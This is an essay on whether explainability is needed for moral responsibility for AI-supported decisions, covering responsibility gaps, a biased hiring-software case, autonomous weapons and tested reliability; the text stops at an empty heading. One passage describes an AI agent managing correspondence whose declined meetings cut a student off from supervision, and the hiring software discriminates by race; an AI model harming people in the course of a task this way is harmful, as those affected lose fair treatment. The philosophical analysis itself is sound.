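# Explainability as a Condition for Moral Responsibility in AI Decisions, Civilian and Military

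## Responsibility, opaque systems and kinds of explanation

Artificial intelligence systems now rank job applicants, read medical scans, estimate whether a convict will reoffend and help soldiers identify targets. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the system gets from one to the other. Explainability is the ability of a system, or of tools applied to it, to make clear to a given person why the system produced an output. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a person who acts on an output that nobody can explain can be morally responsible for the result.

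*From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a hiring case. Herbert, a human-resources manager, has to fill a senior post. His company uses accredited software that recommends which applicants to keep, and he has good reason to believe it is unbiased. The software recommends against April, a Black woman, without giving a reason, and Herbert follows the advice and rejects her. It later turns out that her race and gender drove the recommendation.

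If Herbert had turned April down out of his own prejudice, she could blame him, but he neither shared the software's bias nor knew about it. The developers are not obviously to blame either. As Eva Schmidt, one of the same philosophers, points out in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, they may have tested for discrimination and found none, because the bias shows up only for a rare combination of traits. It is therefore unclear whom April can blame, if anyone.

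### What "responsible" means

Lauwaert and Oimann's *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes senses of "responsibility" using the example of a scientist handling a tube of poison. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and several colleagues die. She is causally responsible, since she played a part in the events that killed them, but few people would condemn her. If she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible, and others could rightly condemn or punish her. In another sense, her "responsibilities" are her duties, such as checking the tubes for cracks. The dispute about AI is mostly about moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, this depends on whether a person bears the right relation to their actions for others to hold them to account.

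Moral responsibility takes at least two forms, accountability and answerability. A person is accountable for an action if they are a fitting target of blame or praise for it. Many philosophers, following P. F. Strawson, explain accountability through emotions such as resentment and gratitude. A person is answerable for an action if others can fairly ask them for reasons that justify it. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) treats answerability as central, arguing that to be responsible is to owe reasons to everyone whom one's action affects. A person can owe reasons without deserving blame. For example, a surgeon who took a justified risk and lost the patient owes the family her reasons, even though she did nothing wrong.

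Baum and colleagues think that April deserves an explanation and should also be able to resent someone fittingly and demand that they make amends. They concede that this is open to debate, and that justice might require only someone who can answer for the decision. They also warn that writers on law and computing use "accountable" in several ways, sometimes more or less as a synonym for "explainable". On that usage, an unexplainable system rules out accountability by definition.

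Legal liability is separate from moral responsibility. A legislature can make the registered keeper of a car pay for any damage it does, whether or not the keeper was at fault. Baum and colleagues mention this kind of strict liability as a way to hold someone legally accountable when there is no proper target for moral blame. April would get some money, but there would still be no one who had wronged her.

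### Control, knowledge and earlier faults

Philosophers usually recognise two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and the two together sufficient. One is the control condition, which requires that the person had the right kind of control over the action. When a bus brakes hard and a standing passenger falls onto a neighbour and breaks her glasses, the passenger causes the damage but has no control over the fall. Some philosophers think the right kind of control requires that the person could have done otherwise, while others think it is enough that the person acted for their own reasons.

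The epistemic condition requires that the person knew, or was in a position to know, what they were doing and its moral significance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates it with John, who presses a button on the wall of a gym, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John knew that he was pressing a button but not that he was knocking Mary over, so, other things being equal, he is not to blame for knocking her over. The example shows why the description of an action matters. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, and only the second description makes the rejection a serious wrong.

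Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to know to be morally responsible for an action. The usual candidates are the nature of the action, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the available alternatives. Some philosophers require the person to have the relevant beliefs consciously in mind at the time, while others accept beliefs the person holds without attending to them. Some deny that a person needs to be aware of what they are doing at all. A looser condition gives Herbert a weaker excuse.

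Ignorance does not always excuse. Suppose John had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or had walked past a sign describing what the button did. Most philosophers would then hold him indirectly responsible for Mary's injury, meaning that his responsibility derives from an earlier fault, such as failing to find out or giving up control. Direct responsibility does not derive from an earlier fault. In the hiring case, an executive who bought the software without asking whether anyone had tested it for bias might be indirectly responsible for what happened to April, even though the executive never saw her application.

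The earlier fault has to meet the same two conditions. John is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that this was wrong and might leave him dangerously ignorant. He may well not have known, in which case any blame would have to rest on a still earlier fault. Philosophers call this the regress argument, and some accept its result and conclude that people are blameworthy much less often than is commonly thought. Anyone who wants to trace the harm done by an AI system back to a careless purchase or a skipped test needs to say how much the buyer or the engineer had to know to be blameworthy.

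### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which an AI system causes harm and no human meets the conditions for being responsible for it. The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argues that the operating manual of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do in normal use. The operator takes responsibility for that behaviour, and the manufacturer for any departure from it. This division breaks down when a machine keeps learning after delivery. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that she misses a costly meeting. The lifts had changed their own parameters since installation, and the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the delay. Opacity makes the problem worse. Engineers can read the rules in an older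 expert system and correct a bad one, but a neural network stores what it has learned in a matrix of numerical weights, which, Matthias writes, people can probe only by feeding it test cases. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions "nobody has enough control" to take responsibility.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns can make choices they did not foresee. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for a stray shell, but if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the order to deploy it influences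 what it does without determining it. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who may be quite reliable killers but are not fully responsible for what they do, and whose commanders do not control them. Sparrow holds that a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, so it would be wrong to use these weapons.

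The two arguments depend mainly on control, though Matthias counts knowledge of the facts as part of control rather than as a separate condition. Sparrow's aircraft has reasons for what it does (perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden), but an explanation of those reasons afterwards would not give the officer any control over the bombing. Herbert, by contrast, can refuse any recommendation, but he does not know what it is based on. Sparrow also notes a military version of Herbert's problem, in which a fighter pilot makes the final decision to fire but relies on an AI display to mark each aircraft as friend or foe.

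Lauwaert and Oimann argue that AI need not create a responsibility gap, and they caution against confusing a gap with a case in which responsible people exist but are hard to identify. For example, nearly 200 people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Someone had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had made mistakes. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Baum and colleagues, however, think that many contributions, each harmless alone, can add up to a harm for which no one is responsible. Better records would help an inquiry establish who was responsible in a case like the ferry, but not in a case where no one was.

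### The human in, on and off the loop

A popular remedy is to keep a person involved. A human in the loop decides each case. A human on the loop supervises the system and can intervene, like the operator in the Uber self-driving car involved in a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. When humans are off the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running. Herbert is in the loop because he makes the final decision after his decision-support system gives a recommendation.

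Matthias doubts the remedy can achieve much. People build many of these machines for places where no expert is available, such as a rural clinic without a pathologist, or for tasks that run too fast for a human to follow. Sparrow expects similar pressure in war, where a weapon that has to wait for human approval will lose to one that does not, and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. Sparrow thinks human approval would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but probably not permanently.

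Even where there is time for a human decision, putting someone in the loop does not by itself make that person responsible. Buddeberg says the person needs an output they can understand, enough familiarity with how the system works, a grasp of the moral and legal considerations, and freedom from time pressure. A manager who clicks "approve" on 300 rankings in an afternoon is only nominally in the loop. Buddeberg doubts that organisations can always find people who meet these requirements.

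### What counts as an explanation

The demand that Herbert's software be explainable is easy to confuse with other demands, such as transparency, which is openness about such things as a system's purpose, training data or code. Some systems are opaque only because the vendor keeps the details secret, and publishing them would help. Baum and colleagues are concerned with the opacity of networks whose workings even the developers cannot understand. Seeing every weight in such a network would not help Herbert understand it.

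Interpretability, in its stricter use, is a property of models simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short list of rules. Explainability is broader because it also covers post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or the system itself produces after the output. These can still come before the human decision, so Herbert might see one on his screen beside April's ranking. Such an explanation can be plausible but misreport what produced the output, so whether he should believe it depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports the actual process.

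Predictability is the degree to which people can say in advance what a system will do in given circumstances. It does not require an explanation. Herbert might learn from years of results that the software usually picks good managers and still not know why it ranked April where it did. Matthias dismisses such statistics, arguing that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their optimum does not rule out an error, and so does not settle who is responsible for one. That seems too quick, since people rely on track records all the time without anyone thinking them irresponsible, but the argument does show that predicting a system's average performance is different from foreseeing a particular failure.

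Traceability means having records that let people reconstruct a decision and identify those behind it. A log could show which version of the software ranked April, when Herbert rejected her and who approved the purchase. She would then know whom to ask, but the log might not show why the software ranked her low.

Anyone calling for an explanation must also specify what needs explaining (one output or the behaviour of the whole system), to whom and when. Designers mostly need an account of the whole system before release, while they can still remove a bias. An operator such as Herbert needs to know, when he decides, why the software made this recommendation, in terms a personnel manager can use. Baum and colleagues add that he may also need some account of how the software works overall. After the decision, April needs reasons she can understand and contest. An investigator also works after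 the event, but can use technical detail that would be useless to April.

An explanation that reaches Herbert a month after he rejected April cannot have put him in a position to know he was discriminating when he rejected her, so it cannot make him directly responsible for the discrimination. It can still help April get an answer and help an investigator find an earlier fault. If Herbert then keeps using the software unchanged, he will no longer have the excuse that he was not in a position to know.

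### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

An explanation of an action can be accurate without justifying the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One reason in favour of the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. Philosophers call this a normative or justifying reason. But a corrupt minister may introduce the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, and it does not justify the tax. A motivating reason can even be false, as when Othello kills Desdemona for being unfaithful although she has been faithful.

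Baum and colleagues apply the distinction to software. They use "motivating reasons" to mean the pieces of information that a system relies on to produce its output, without supposing that the system is aware of anything. They argue that an explanation should report these reasons because systems make mistakes, and a list of good reasons for rejecting April would hide the mistake if none of them had affected the ranking. If the software relied on her race but the explanation cited her lack of experience, Herbert might have a respectable case for rejecting her and not know that he was passing on a discriminatory judgement.

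Herbert's own motivating reason may simply be that the software advised against April. Whether that reason also justifies the rejection depends on whether he is entitled to rely on the software. People who disagree about explainability often disagree about that entitlement.

### Three claims about explanation and responsibility

People who say that responsibility requires explainability may mean any of three things:

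- The strong claim is that nobody is responsible for the outcome of an AI-supported decision without an explanation of the system's output.
- The operator claim is that the person who acts on the output is not directly responsible without one.
- The weak claim is that explanations merely make responsibility easier to bear or to assign.

The strong claim entails the operator claim, but not vice versa. Herbert might not be directly responsible for the discrimination, while the executive who bought untested software is indirectly responsible for it. One clear case of this kind would refute the strong claim but not the operator claim.

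Baum and colleagues defend a restricted version of the operator claim. It covers many cases in which the human and the system disagree and the human's own reasons are not conclusive, and they allow that responsibility may be secured in other ways. They also quote Luciano Floridi and co-authors, who hold that making people accountable for a bad outcome would require "some understanding of why this outcome arose". The quotation sounds like the strong claim, but it can also mean that investigators must understand an outcome before they can tell who was responsible for it, which is much closer to the weak claim.

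The strong and operator claims depend largely on what the control and epistemic conditions require, so philosophical argument can do much to settle them. The weak claim is partly empirical. It could be false even if explanations seemed helpful in theory, for example if they led people like Herbert to trust bad recommendations more.

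## Whether a person can be blamed for a decision whose basis is hidden

Most arguments for explainability start from the people on the receiving end of a decision. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* starts instead from what the decision-maker needs, and so do Baum and colleagues. Their argument has four parts:

- When an AI-supported decision does someone a serious wrong, there should be a person whom others can rightly blame for it.
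- The people who built, bought or approved the system often cannot be that person, so a human should usually make the final decision.
- That human is directly responsible for the wrong only if they were in a position to know that they were committing it.
- Without an explanation of the system's recommendation, they often are not in that position.

Baum and colleagues conclude that explanations are often the best way to ensure that someone is accountable.

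### Whether someone must be blameable

Baum and colleagues want there to be someone to blame partly because of the incentive this creates. If others can blame Herbert for a discriminatory rejection, he has a motive to think carefully before following the software. Relying on someone at the developer to have that motive instead may not work, they argue, because nobody there may have been able to foresee the discrimination. And if all the blame did fall on the developer, the companies using the software could apply it carelessly without being blamed.

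This shows that somebody should stand to lose something when the software discriminates, but a fine imposed regardless of fault would achieve that too. Baum and colleagues suspect that many people would dislike penalising someone who was not responsible. They make a better point in a footnote, which is that a person who meets the conditions for responsibility is better able to respond to an incentive. Fear of punishment will not make a manager discriminate less if he cannot tell which of his rejections are discriminatory. But then the explanation is useful because it helps Herbert avoid discriminating, whether or not anyone blames him.

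They also appeal to justice, comparing April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. If nobody is responsible for what happened to April, she is in the same moral position as Berta, harmed with no one to blame. That seems wrong, because many people set up and used the system that harmed April. The comparison does suggest that people owe April something that nobody owes Berta, but it is less clear that they owe her someone to blame. Suppose an explanation tells Herbert that April's race lowered her ranking. If he is decent, he continues to consider her, and there is no discriminatory rejection to blame anyone for. The explanation gives her someone to blame only if he rejects her anyway.

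Kevin Baum has since put more weight on answerability, at least for AI agents, which carry out many steps without asking permission for each. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe the head of a research group who lets an agent manage her correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, and the meetings it declines gradually cut a student off from supervision. They argue that she owes the student an answer even if she could not have foreseen this and did nothing wrong, because she could have taken precautions earlier. They call this strict moral answerability. She can justify what happened or offer an excuse, and she is open to blame only if she can do neither. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct what the agent took into account.

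This is compatible with the 2022 argument, which is about blame for decisions where a person reviews recommendations one at a time. But it weakens the case for insisting on blame. If Herbert's company owed April an answer and compensation regardless of what Herbert knew, she would already be much better off than Berta. That might still not be enough, because turning a person down for her race is an insult as well as a loss, and people normally resent insults. This is a reason to want someone accountable, but other reasons can outweigh it.

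### Why not blame the developers or the buyers?

If the software rejects April by itself, no human makes the decision, so a person can be at most indirectly responsible for it. Baum and colleagues doubt that indirect responsibility can often be assigned. When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, those who might be responsible include the manufacturer, the supplier of the laser sensors and the company that owned the car. An inquiry that settles on one company still has to find the responsible person inside it. The confusion also makes it easier for guilty companies to escape blame.

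Even a thorough inquiry may find nobody at fault. Developers often have no data on traits such as sexual orientation, so they cannot easily test for bias based on them, and a system's overall statistics may look fine while it treats one group badly. Baum and colleagues also imagine hiring software that in rare cases puts Black queer women from poor backgrounds at a disadvantage, even though its developers built the least biased system anyone could and seem to have done nothing wrong.

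They therefore want a person to see each recommendation and make the final decision. April would then have an obvious person to blame, but that person may not be the right one. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on human oversight of AI, argues that people are responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions led to it and they understood the situation well enough. It warns that overseers can become scapegoats when their responsibilities are unclear.

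A difficulty for the proposal is that letting Herbert overrule the least biased software may produce more wrongful rejections, if the software discriminates less than he would. The company would then be accepting extra discrimination in order to have somebody to blame for it. Baum and colleagues say it would still be desirable to have someone responsible for each biased rejection, but not how much extra bias that would be worth.

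### What Herbert is in a position to know

In the first version of the hiring case, Herbert follows the software's advice. He is not directly responsible for discriminating, because he is not in a position to know that he is doing it. He is not indirectly responsible either, because he had good reason to trust the software.

If the software relied directly on April's race and Herbert learns this from an explanation, he can know that following the advice would be discriminatory. This is harder to know if the software relied on proxies, innocent-looking facts that correlate with race. Baum and colleagues suppose that it gave weight to her university, hobbies and zip code. They think Herbert might notice that the university is a historically Black one and that most people in the neighbourhood are Black. He could then check whether the software gives similar candidates similar ratings. He would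 not be certain, but he could know that following the recommendation "may very well be discriminatory".

As they admit, this works only if Herbert knows what to look for. It also works only if there are a few telling items to show him. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that a system may use hundreds or thousands of variables that each contribute a little, so singling out a few as the reasons could be misleading. If the bias against April comes from 400 weak correlations, perhaps none of them will look suspicious. Comparing her with similar candidates might still expose the bias, but the company could run that test of the software's behavior without any explanation, and on far more files than Herbert has.

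It is also unclear how much suspicion is enough to make Herbert responsible. Anyone who follows the news knows that hiring software can be biased. If knowing that a rejection might be discriminatory is enough, Herbert may be responsible even without an explanation. If it is not enough, an explanation that only makes him suspicious does not make him responsible either. This is probably a matter of degree. Knowing that software can be biased in general gives him little reason to doubt one ranking by an accredited system, but a list of factors headed by a historically Black college gives him good reason to doubt it. If he ignores the list, he is to blame for running a serious risk of discriminating against April, which is not quite the same as discriminating knowingly.

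*Find the Gap* makes a broader challenge to the emphasis on knowledge. It argues that people routinely act without full knowledge or control, and that if this removed responsibility, responsibility would make no sense among humans either. It treats responsibility as a flexible set of social practices and, drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, holds that these practices can be justified because they make people more responsible agents. On this view, it might be right to blame Herbert if that led him to ask better questions about the next ranking. This argument has some merit, but it helps only if somebody can answer his questions. If nobody could have told him what was wrong with the ranking, blame would teach him only to stop using the software, though that may be the right lesson.

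### When Herbert and the software disagree

In the second version, Herbert has read the ten leading applications and placed April among the best three. She has more relevant experience than most of the others, has great grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The software leaves her off its shortlist of three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so a contrary recommendation can reasonably make him doubt them. He knows that accredited software may have hidden bugs or biases. But it may also have picked up a pattern he missed, for instance that applicants with her combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. In that case, the strengths that impressed him would together count against hiring her.

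Herbert cannot tell whether he or the software is right. Baum and colleagues argue that his choice will therefore be arbitrary, because he cannot weigh his own reasons against the software's reasons, which he cannot see. He does not know whether dropping April would wrong her or whether keeping her would harm the company. Even if he wanted to damage the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he would not know which choice to make. Since he cannot choose in a way that serves his goals, good or bad, they conclude that he is not directly responsible for the decision.

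They turn this into a dilemma for anyone who wants to give human decision-makers unexplained recommendations. If Herbert and the software agree, or if his own reasons are conclusive, the recommendation is pointless because he would have made the same decision anyway. If he and the software disagree and his reasons are not conclusive, the recommendation could improve his decision, but it leaves him without the knowledge he needs to be responsible for it.

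The claim that agreement is pointless seems too strong. When a second doctor reads a scan and reaches the same diagnosis, the first has reason to be more confident, even if the second says nothing else. An unexplained disagreement can also be useful, because it can prompt Herbert to look at April's file again.

Herbert may still be responsible for what he does next even though he cannot tell who is right. Suppose two equally good consultants give a doctor opposite advice and leave before she can ask why. She would be to blame if she tossed a coin when she could have ordered another test. Herbert can interview April, ask a colleague to read her file or shortlist four people instead of three. Baum and colleagues also allow that a known track record can sometimes settle the matter. If he tries everything and is still torn, his choice may be arbitrary, but he knows that it is, and he can be responsible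 for how he handled the uncertainty. He would still not be directly responsible for discriminating if his decision turned out to be discriminatory.

Baum and colleagues think the disagreement leaves Herbert even less aware of what he is doing than in the first version. But in one respect he has less of an excuse, because he had his own grounds for thinking April was among the best candidates. If he rejects her without a second look, he ignores a warning he didn't have in the first version.

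### Explanations that give reasons

People who disagree about an applicant usually try to settle it by exchanging reasons, and Baum and colleagues want software to do something similar. They distinguish two kinds of dispute that an explanation should help Herbert resolve. In a disagreement of fact, he and the software represent the world differently. For example, he may believe that April has more experience than the others when she does not. In a disagreement of relation, they use the same facts but give them different weights or count them for opposite conclusions.

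Baum and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a variant in which Herbert has few scruples, and he and the software both have the information that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The software no longer counts Yale in April's favour and treats the bribe as evidence that she lacks integrity. Herbert also stops counting Yale, but he takes the bribe as a point in her favour because it shows that her family is rich and well connected. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the output. Herbert might learn from one that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, but he still could not tell whether the bribe had merely cancelled the credit for Yale or had also counted against her. Baum and colleagues therefore want explanations to state which facts counted for and against a candidate, which facts changed the force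 of others, and how strong each reason was.

Having that information makes Herbert responsible for his decision, whether or not he chooses well. He might see that the point about bribery is valid, or he might overrule the software because he likes rich families.

Baum and colleagues argue that if a system reliably moves from some kinds of input to some kinds of recommendation, it behaves in that respect like something that reasons. Talk of its reasons may still sound like a metaphor, since the system need not be aware of the information it relies on. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend explaining a system's outputs by its reasons against four objections, starting from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well.

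The practical obstacles are more serious. A neural network may have no reasoning process of the relevant sort, or its process may be hidden across thousands of artificial neurons or too complicated for a human to grasp. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons people give for their own actions also simplify something much more complex, but are still useful. They suggest building a simpler model that gives much the same recommendations for similar cases, and attributing reasons to that model. This is hard to reconcile with their demand that an explanation cite the information that actually contributed to the output. A simpler model could match the software's recommendation about April while relying on different facts, and Herbert would then be weighing reasons that the software never used.

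Even a faithful explanation may leave Herbert dependent on the software. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes AI outputs that people can verify independently from those they cannot, and the same distinction applies to the reasons in an explanation. If the software has April's work experience wrong, Herbert can check her CV. If it ranked her low on the grounds that people like her leave early, a short explanation would not include the data he needs to check this.

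### Limits on what explanations can do

In the Herbert case, Kozlovski agrees that, without an explanation, Herbert is not accountable for the discrimination, and thinks Herbert is not answerable for it either. Herbert can say why he trusted the software but not why it ranked April low, so he is little more than a messenger. The rejection also does not express his values, so it would be unfair to conclude from it that he is a racist.

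But Kozlovski doubts that the explanations Baum and colleagues recommend would fully solve the problem. Besides the difficulty with thousands of small factors, there is the difficulty of weighing considerations against one another. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of someone choosing between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither need be better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal in value. Kozlovski thinks many decisions are like this, and gives the military example of an officer deciding how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. The officer has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation, with no common unit for measuring them. A decision-support system could assign each consideration a precise number, but the numbers would make the decision seem more exact than it is.

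The same problem arises when a system recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another. If good reasons favour each patient and the balance does not settle the matter, the doctor needs to know how the system weighed the first patient's age against everything that favoured the other patient, not just that it chose her because of her age. Some theorists suggest that a system should make no recommendation in such cases, but if such cases are common, the system would often be no help to the doctor.

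Kozlovski thinks these problems matter less for accountability than for answerability, because accountability mainly requires ensuring that a decision does not rest on clearly bad reasons. That is a significant concession to Baum and colleagues, since April suspects that the decision rested on a bad reason. However, it is easier to reveal a bad reason with an explanation than to rule one out. A list of the five most important factors may show Herbert that race was one of them, but if race is not listed, it may still have influenced the decision as a less important factor.

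Kozlovski also quotes Filippo Santoni de Sio, who helped develop an influential theory of meaningful human control over AI. The theory requires, among other things, that at least one person understand a system's capabilities and appreciate their own responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio considers explainability useful for closing responsibility gaps but "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition". A person might understand a system's capabilities well enough to meet the theory's requirement without being given a reason for each output.

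Isaac Taylor also finds significant limits on how far existing explanation techniques can close responsibility gaps. *Is explainable AI responsible AI?* (2024) examines the idea that these gaps arise because people do not know how an AI system will behave in future, and that explanation techniques could supply that knowledge. Taylor concludes that keeping people responsible may take different techniques in different circumstances, and perhaps new ones that avoid the problems of those available now.

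Taylor is concerned with a different kind of ignorance from Herbert's. Herbert has the software's recommendation when he decides, but he doesn't know how it was produced. The executive considering buying the software needs to know how it will treat future applicants. An explanation of April's ranking might help Herbert but be almost useless to the executive, because the next applicant may have a different combination of traits. A general account of how the software works might help the executive but not be detailed enough for Herbert to see what went wrong with April's ranking. So a technique that makes one of them responsible need not make the other responsible.

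### Whether the argument excuses those who know least

On this argument, the less Herbert knows, the less others can blame him. Baum and colleagues accept that if he has never heard of biased software, the list of proxies may mean nothing to him. He may then not be responsible for the discrimination, even though he had an explanation. They suggest that someone else may be indirectly responsible in that case for failing to make sure he was competent to do the job.

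Herbert still cannot protect himself by refusing to look, because the epistemic condition requires only that he was in a position to know. A manager who leaves a clear explanation unread therefore has no excuse. The greater worry is that the company may prefer software that gives no explanations, because its managers then cannot be blamed for ignoring them.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, offer one way to resist excuses based on ignorance. They borrow the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act by which a person culpably damages their own ability to know something. A hospital that adopts an opaque diagnostic system loses some insight into the basis for its diagnoses and the errors they may contain, while a hospital that does without the system is left with human bias and error. Lang and colleagues conclude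 that clinicians and hospitals will be culpably ignorant of something whichever option they choose.

That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because if every choice leaves a doctor ignorant of something, her ignorance alone hardly shows that she did wrong. The idea is more plausible where people had a real alternative. Suppose Herbert's company could have bought equally accurate software that gave faithful explanations, but chose the opaque product because it would be harder to sue over. The managers who chose it would have kept Herbert ignorant on purpose, and they would be indirectly responsible for the discrimination if they knew such harm might follow.

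Explanations can also move blame onto the wrong person. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that explainable AI may conflict with one of the reasons people give for wanting it, which is to close the responsibility gap. It also reports a worry that explainable systems give designers too much control over what users and patients see. A vendor could attach three vague factors to every ranking and then say that Herbert had been in a position to know. Baum and colleagues' argument applies only if the explanation is good enough to alert a competent manager to the problem.

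### Exceptions for cars but not for weapons

Baum and colleagues accept that some responsibility gaps are tolerable. A streaming service's film recommendations may be discriminatory, but the stakes are too low to justify having a person answer for each one. Extreme time pressure can also justify a gap. Full automation may be the better choice if self-driving cars prove clearly safer than human drivers in some settings, and emergencies are rare but leave no time to hand over control with an explanation. They add that it may sometimes be enough to compensate people for having no one to hold responsible.

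They refuse to extend the argument about cars to lethal autonomous weapons. They write in a footnote that the stakes with such weapons are too high for the advantages of full automation to outweigh the lack of anyone directly responsible.

High stakes alone cannot justify treating autonomous weapons differently from self-driving cars, because cars also kill people. A supporter of autonomous weapons could argue, as Baum and colleagues do about cars, that a weapon which made fewer mistakes than soldiers would save lives, and that this would justify accepting the responsibility gap. To answer this argument, Baum and colleagues need another reason to treat the two cases differently. They could argue that a weapon selects people to attack, whereas a car kills by accident while carrying out a peaceful task. They could also appeal to Sparrow's principle that a just war requires someone to be responsible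 for each death. Either reason might justify the distinction, but they defend neither in their footnote.

Wood (2024), replying to a different article by Taylor, doubts that the gap would arise. Wood argues that in almost all cases, one or more humans will obviously be responsible for deploying a so-called autonomous weapon and for everything that follows. If that is right, a commander could be responsible for a weapon's killings even without an explanation of each one. Baum and colleagues could reply that the commander would be directly responsible only for the deployment, and that responsibility for a particular unlawful killing would still depend on whether the commander could have foreseen it.

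### What follows for the three claims

The argument does not support the strong claim. Baum and colleagues turn to a human decision-maker because indirect responsibility often fails, but they do not say it always fails. Suppose the executives at Herbert's company had seen test results showing that the software marked down Black women, and had bought it anyway without telling him. They would be responsible for what happened to April even if nobody could explain her ranking, so the strong claim is false.

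The argument does support a limited form of the operator claim. If nothing alerts Herbert to the bias, he is not directly responsible for discriminating against April. He may still be responsible for rejecting her, and for how he dealt with any doubts he had. But an explanation is only one thing that could alert him. If a colleague had shown him those test results before he rejected her, he could have known that he might well be discriminating, even without an explanation of why the software ranked April where it did.

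## Whether tested reliability can take the place of an explanation

People often rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still cannot say for certain why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to prescribe both, because patients who took them got better. Some philosophers think AI systems should be held to the same standard as drugs, so that thorough testing is required and an explanation is welcome but optional. If they are right, someone who acts on an unexplained output may know enough to be responsible for the result, as long as they know how often outputs of that kind are correct.

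### The case for relying on results

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that tested reliability can take the place of an explanation in medicine. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the forces acting on it, but doctors only partly understand what causes disease, and a plausible explanation can mislead them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong. London also thinks doctors are more opaque than people suppose. As Lang and colleagues summarise the point, an experienced doctor forms an overall impression of a patient, and often nobody else can see or look up what it is based on.

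London concludes that hospitals should choose the most accurate system available, because a less accurate one will miss diseases or send healthy people for needless tests. On this view, a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend such models against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. The charge is persuasive only if simpler models are less accurate, and Stefan Buijsman notes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that experiments have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Where a simple model is just as accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque one.

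Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, supply a general theory, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Hospital staff who use a reliable system to calculate chemotherapy doses can trust a given dose even though none of them can follow the calculation. Four kinds of evidence can show that a system is reliable:

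- Developers have compared its outputs with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They have checked that its results reflect the problem and are not artefacts of the model.
- The methods behind it have a record of success.
- Experts in the field have assessed it.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations alone could justify trusting a diagnostic program. If a second program produces a heat map of the features behind a diagnosis, the doctor has to trust that program too, and it may be just as opaque as the first.

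Durán and Jongsma do not think a doctor should do whatever a reliable system recommends. Suppose a system warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the warning and put safety first, but they still have to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma hold doctors accountable for such decisions. They add that doctors can be responsible for mistakes caused by an MRI scanner without fully understanding how it works. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a radiologist can often recognise a faulty scan, whereas a wrong diagnosis from an opaque system may look just like a right one.

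A system can also be reliable at one task and dangerous at another. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real. Hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatics by denying them that treatment.

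The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem, which seems to strongly favor explainability. London instead concludes that the model accurately predicted who would die under standard care, but that nobody had tested it for deciding who needed care. A trial of that second use would probably have exposed the problem, but patients might have been harmed in the process. People who could read the model spotted the problem beforehand.

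### When a person and a system disagree

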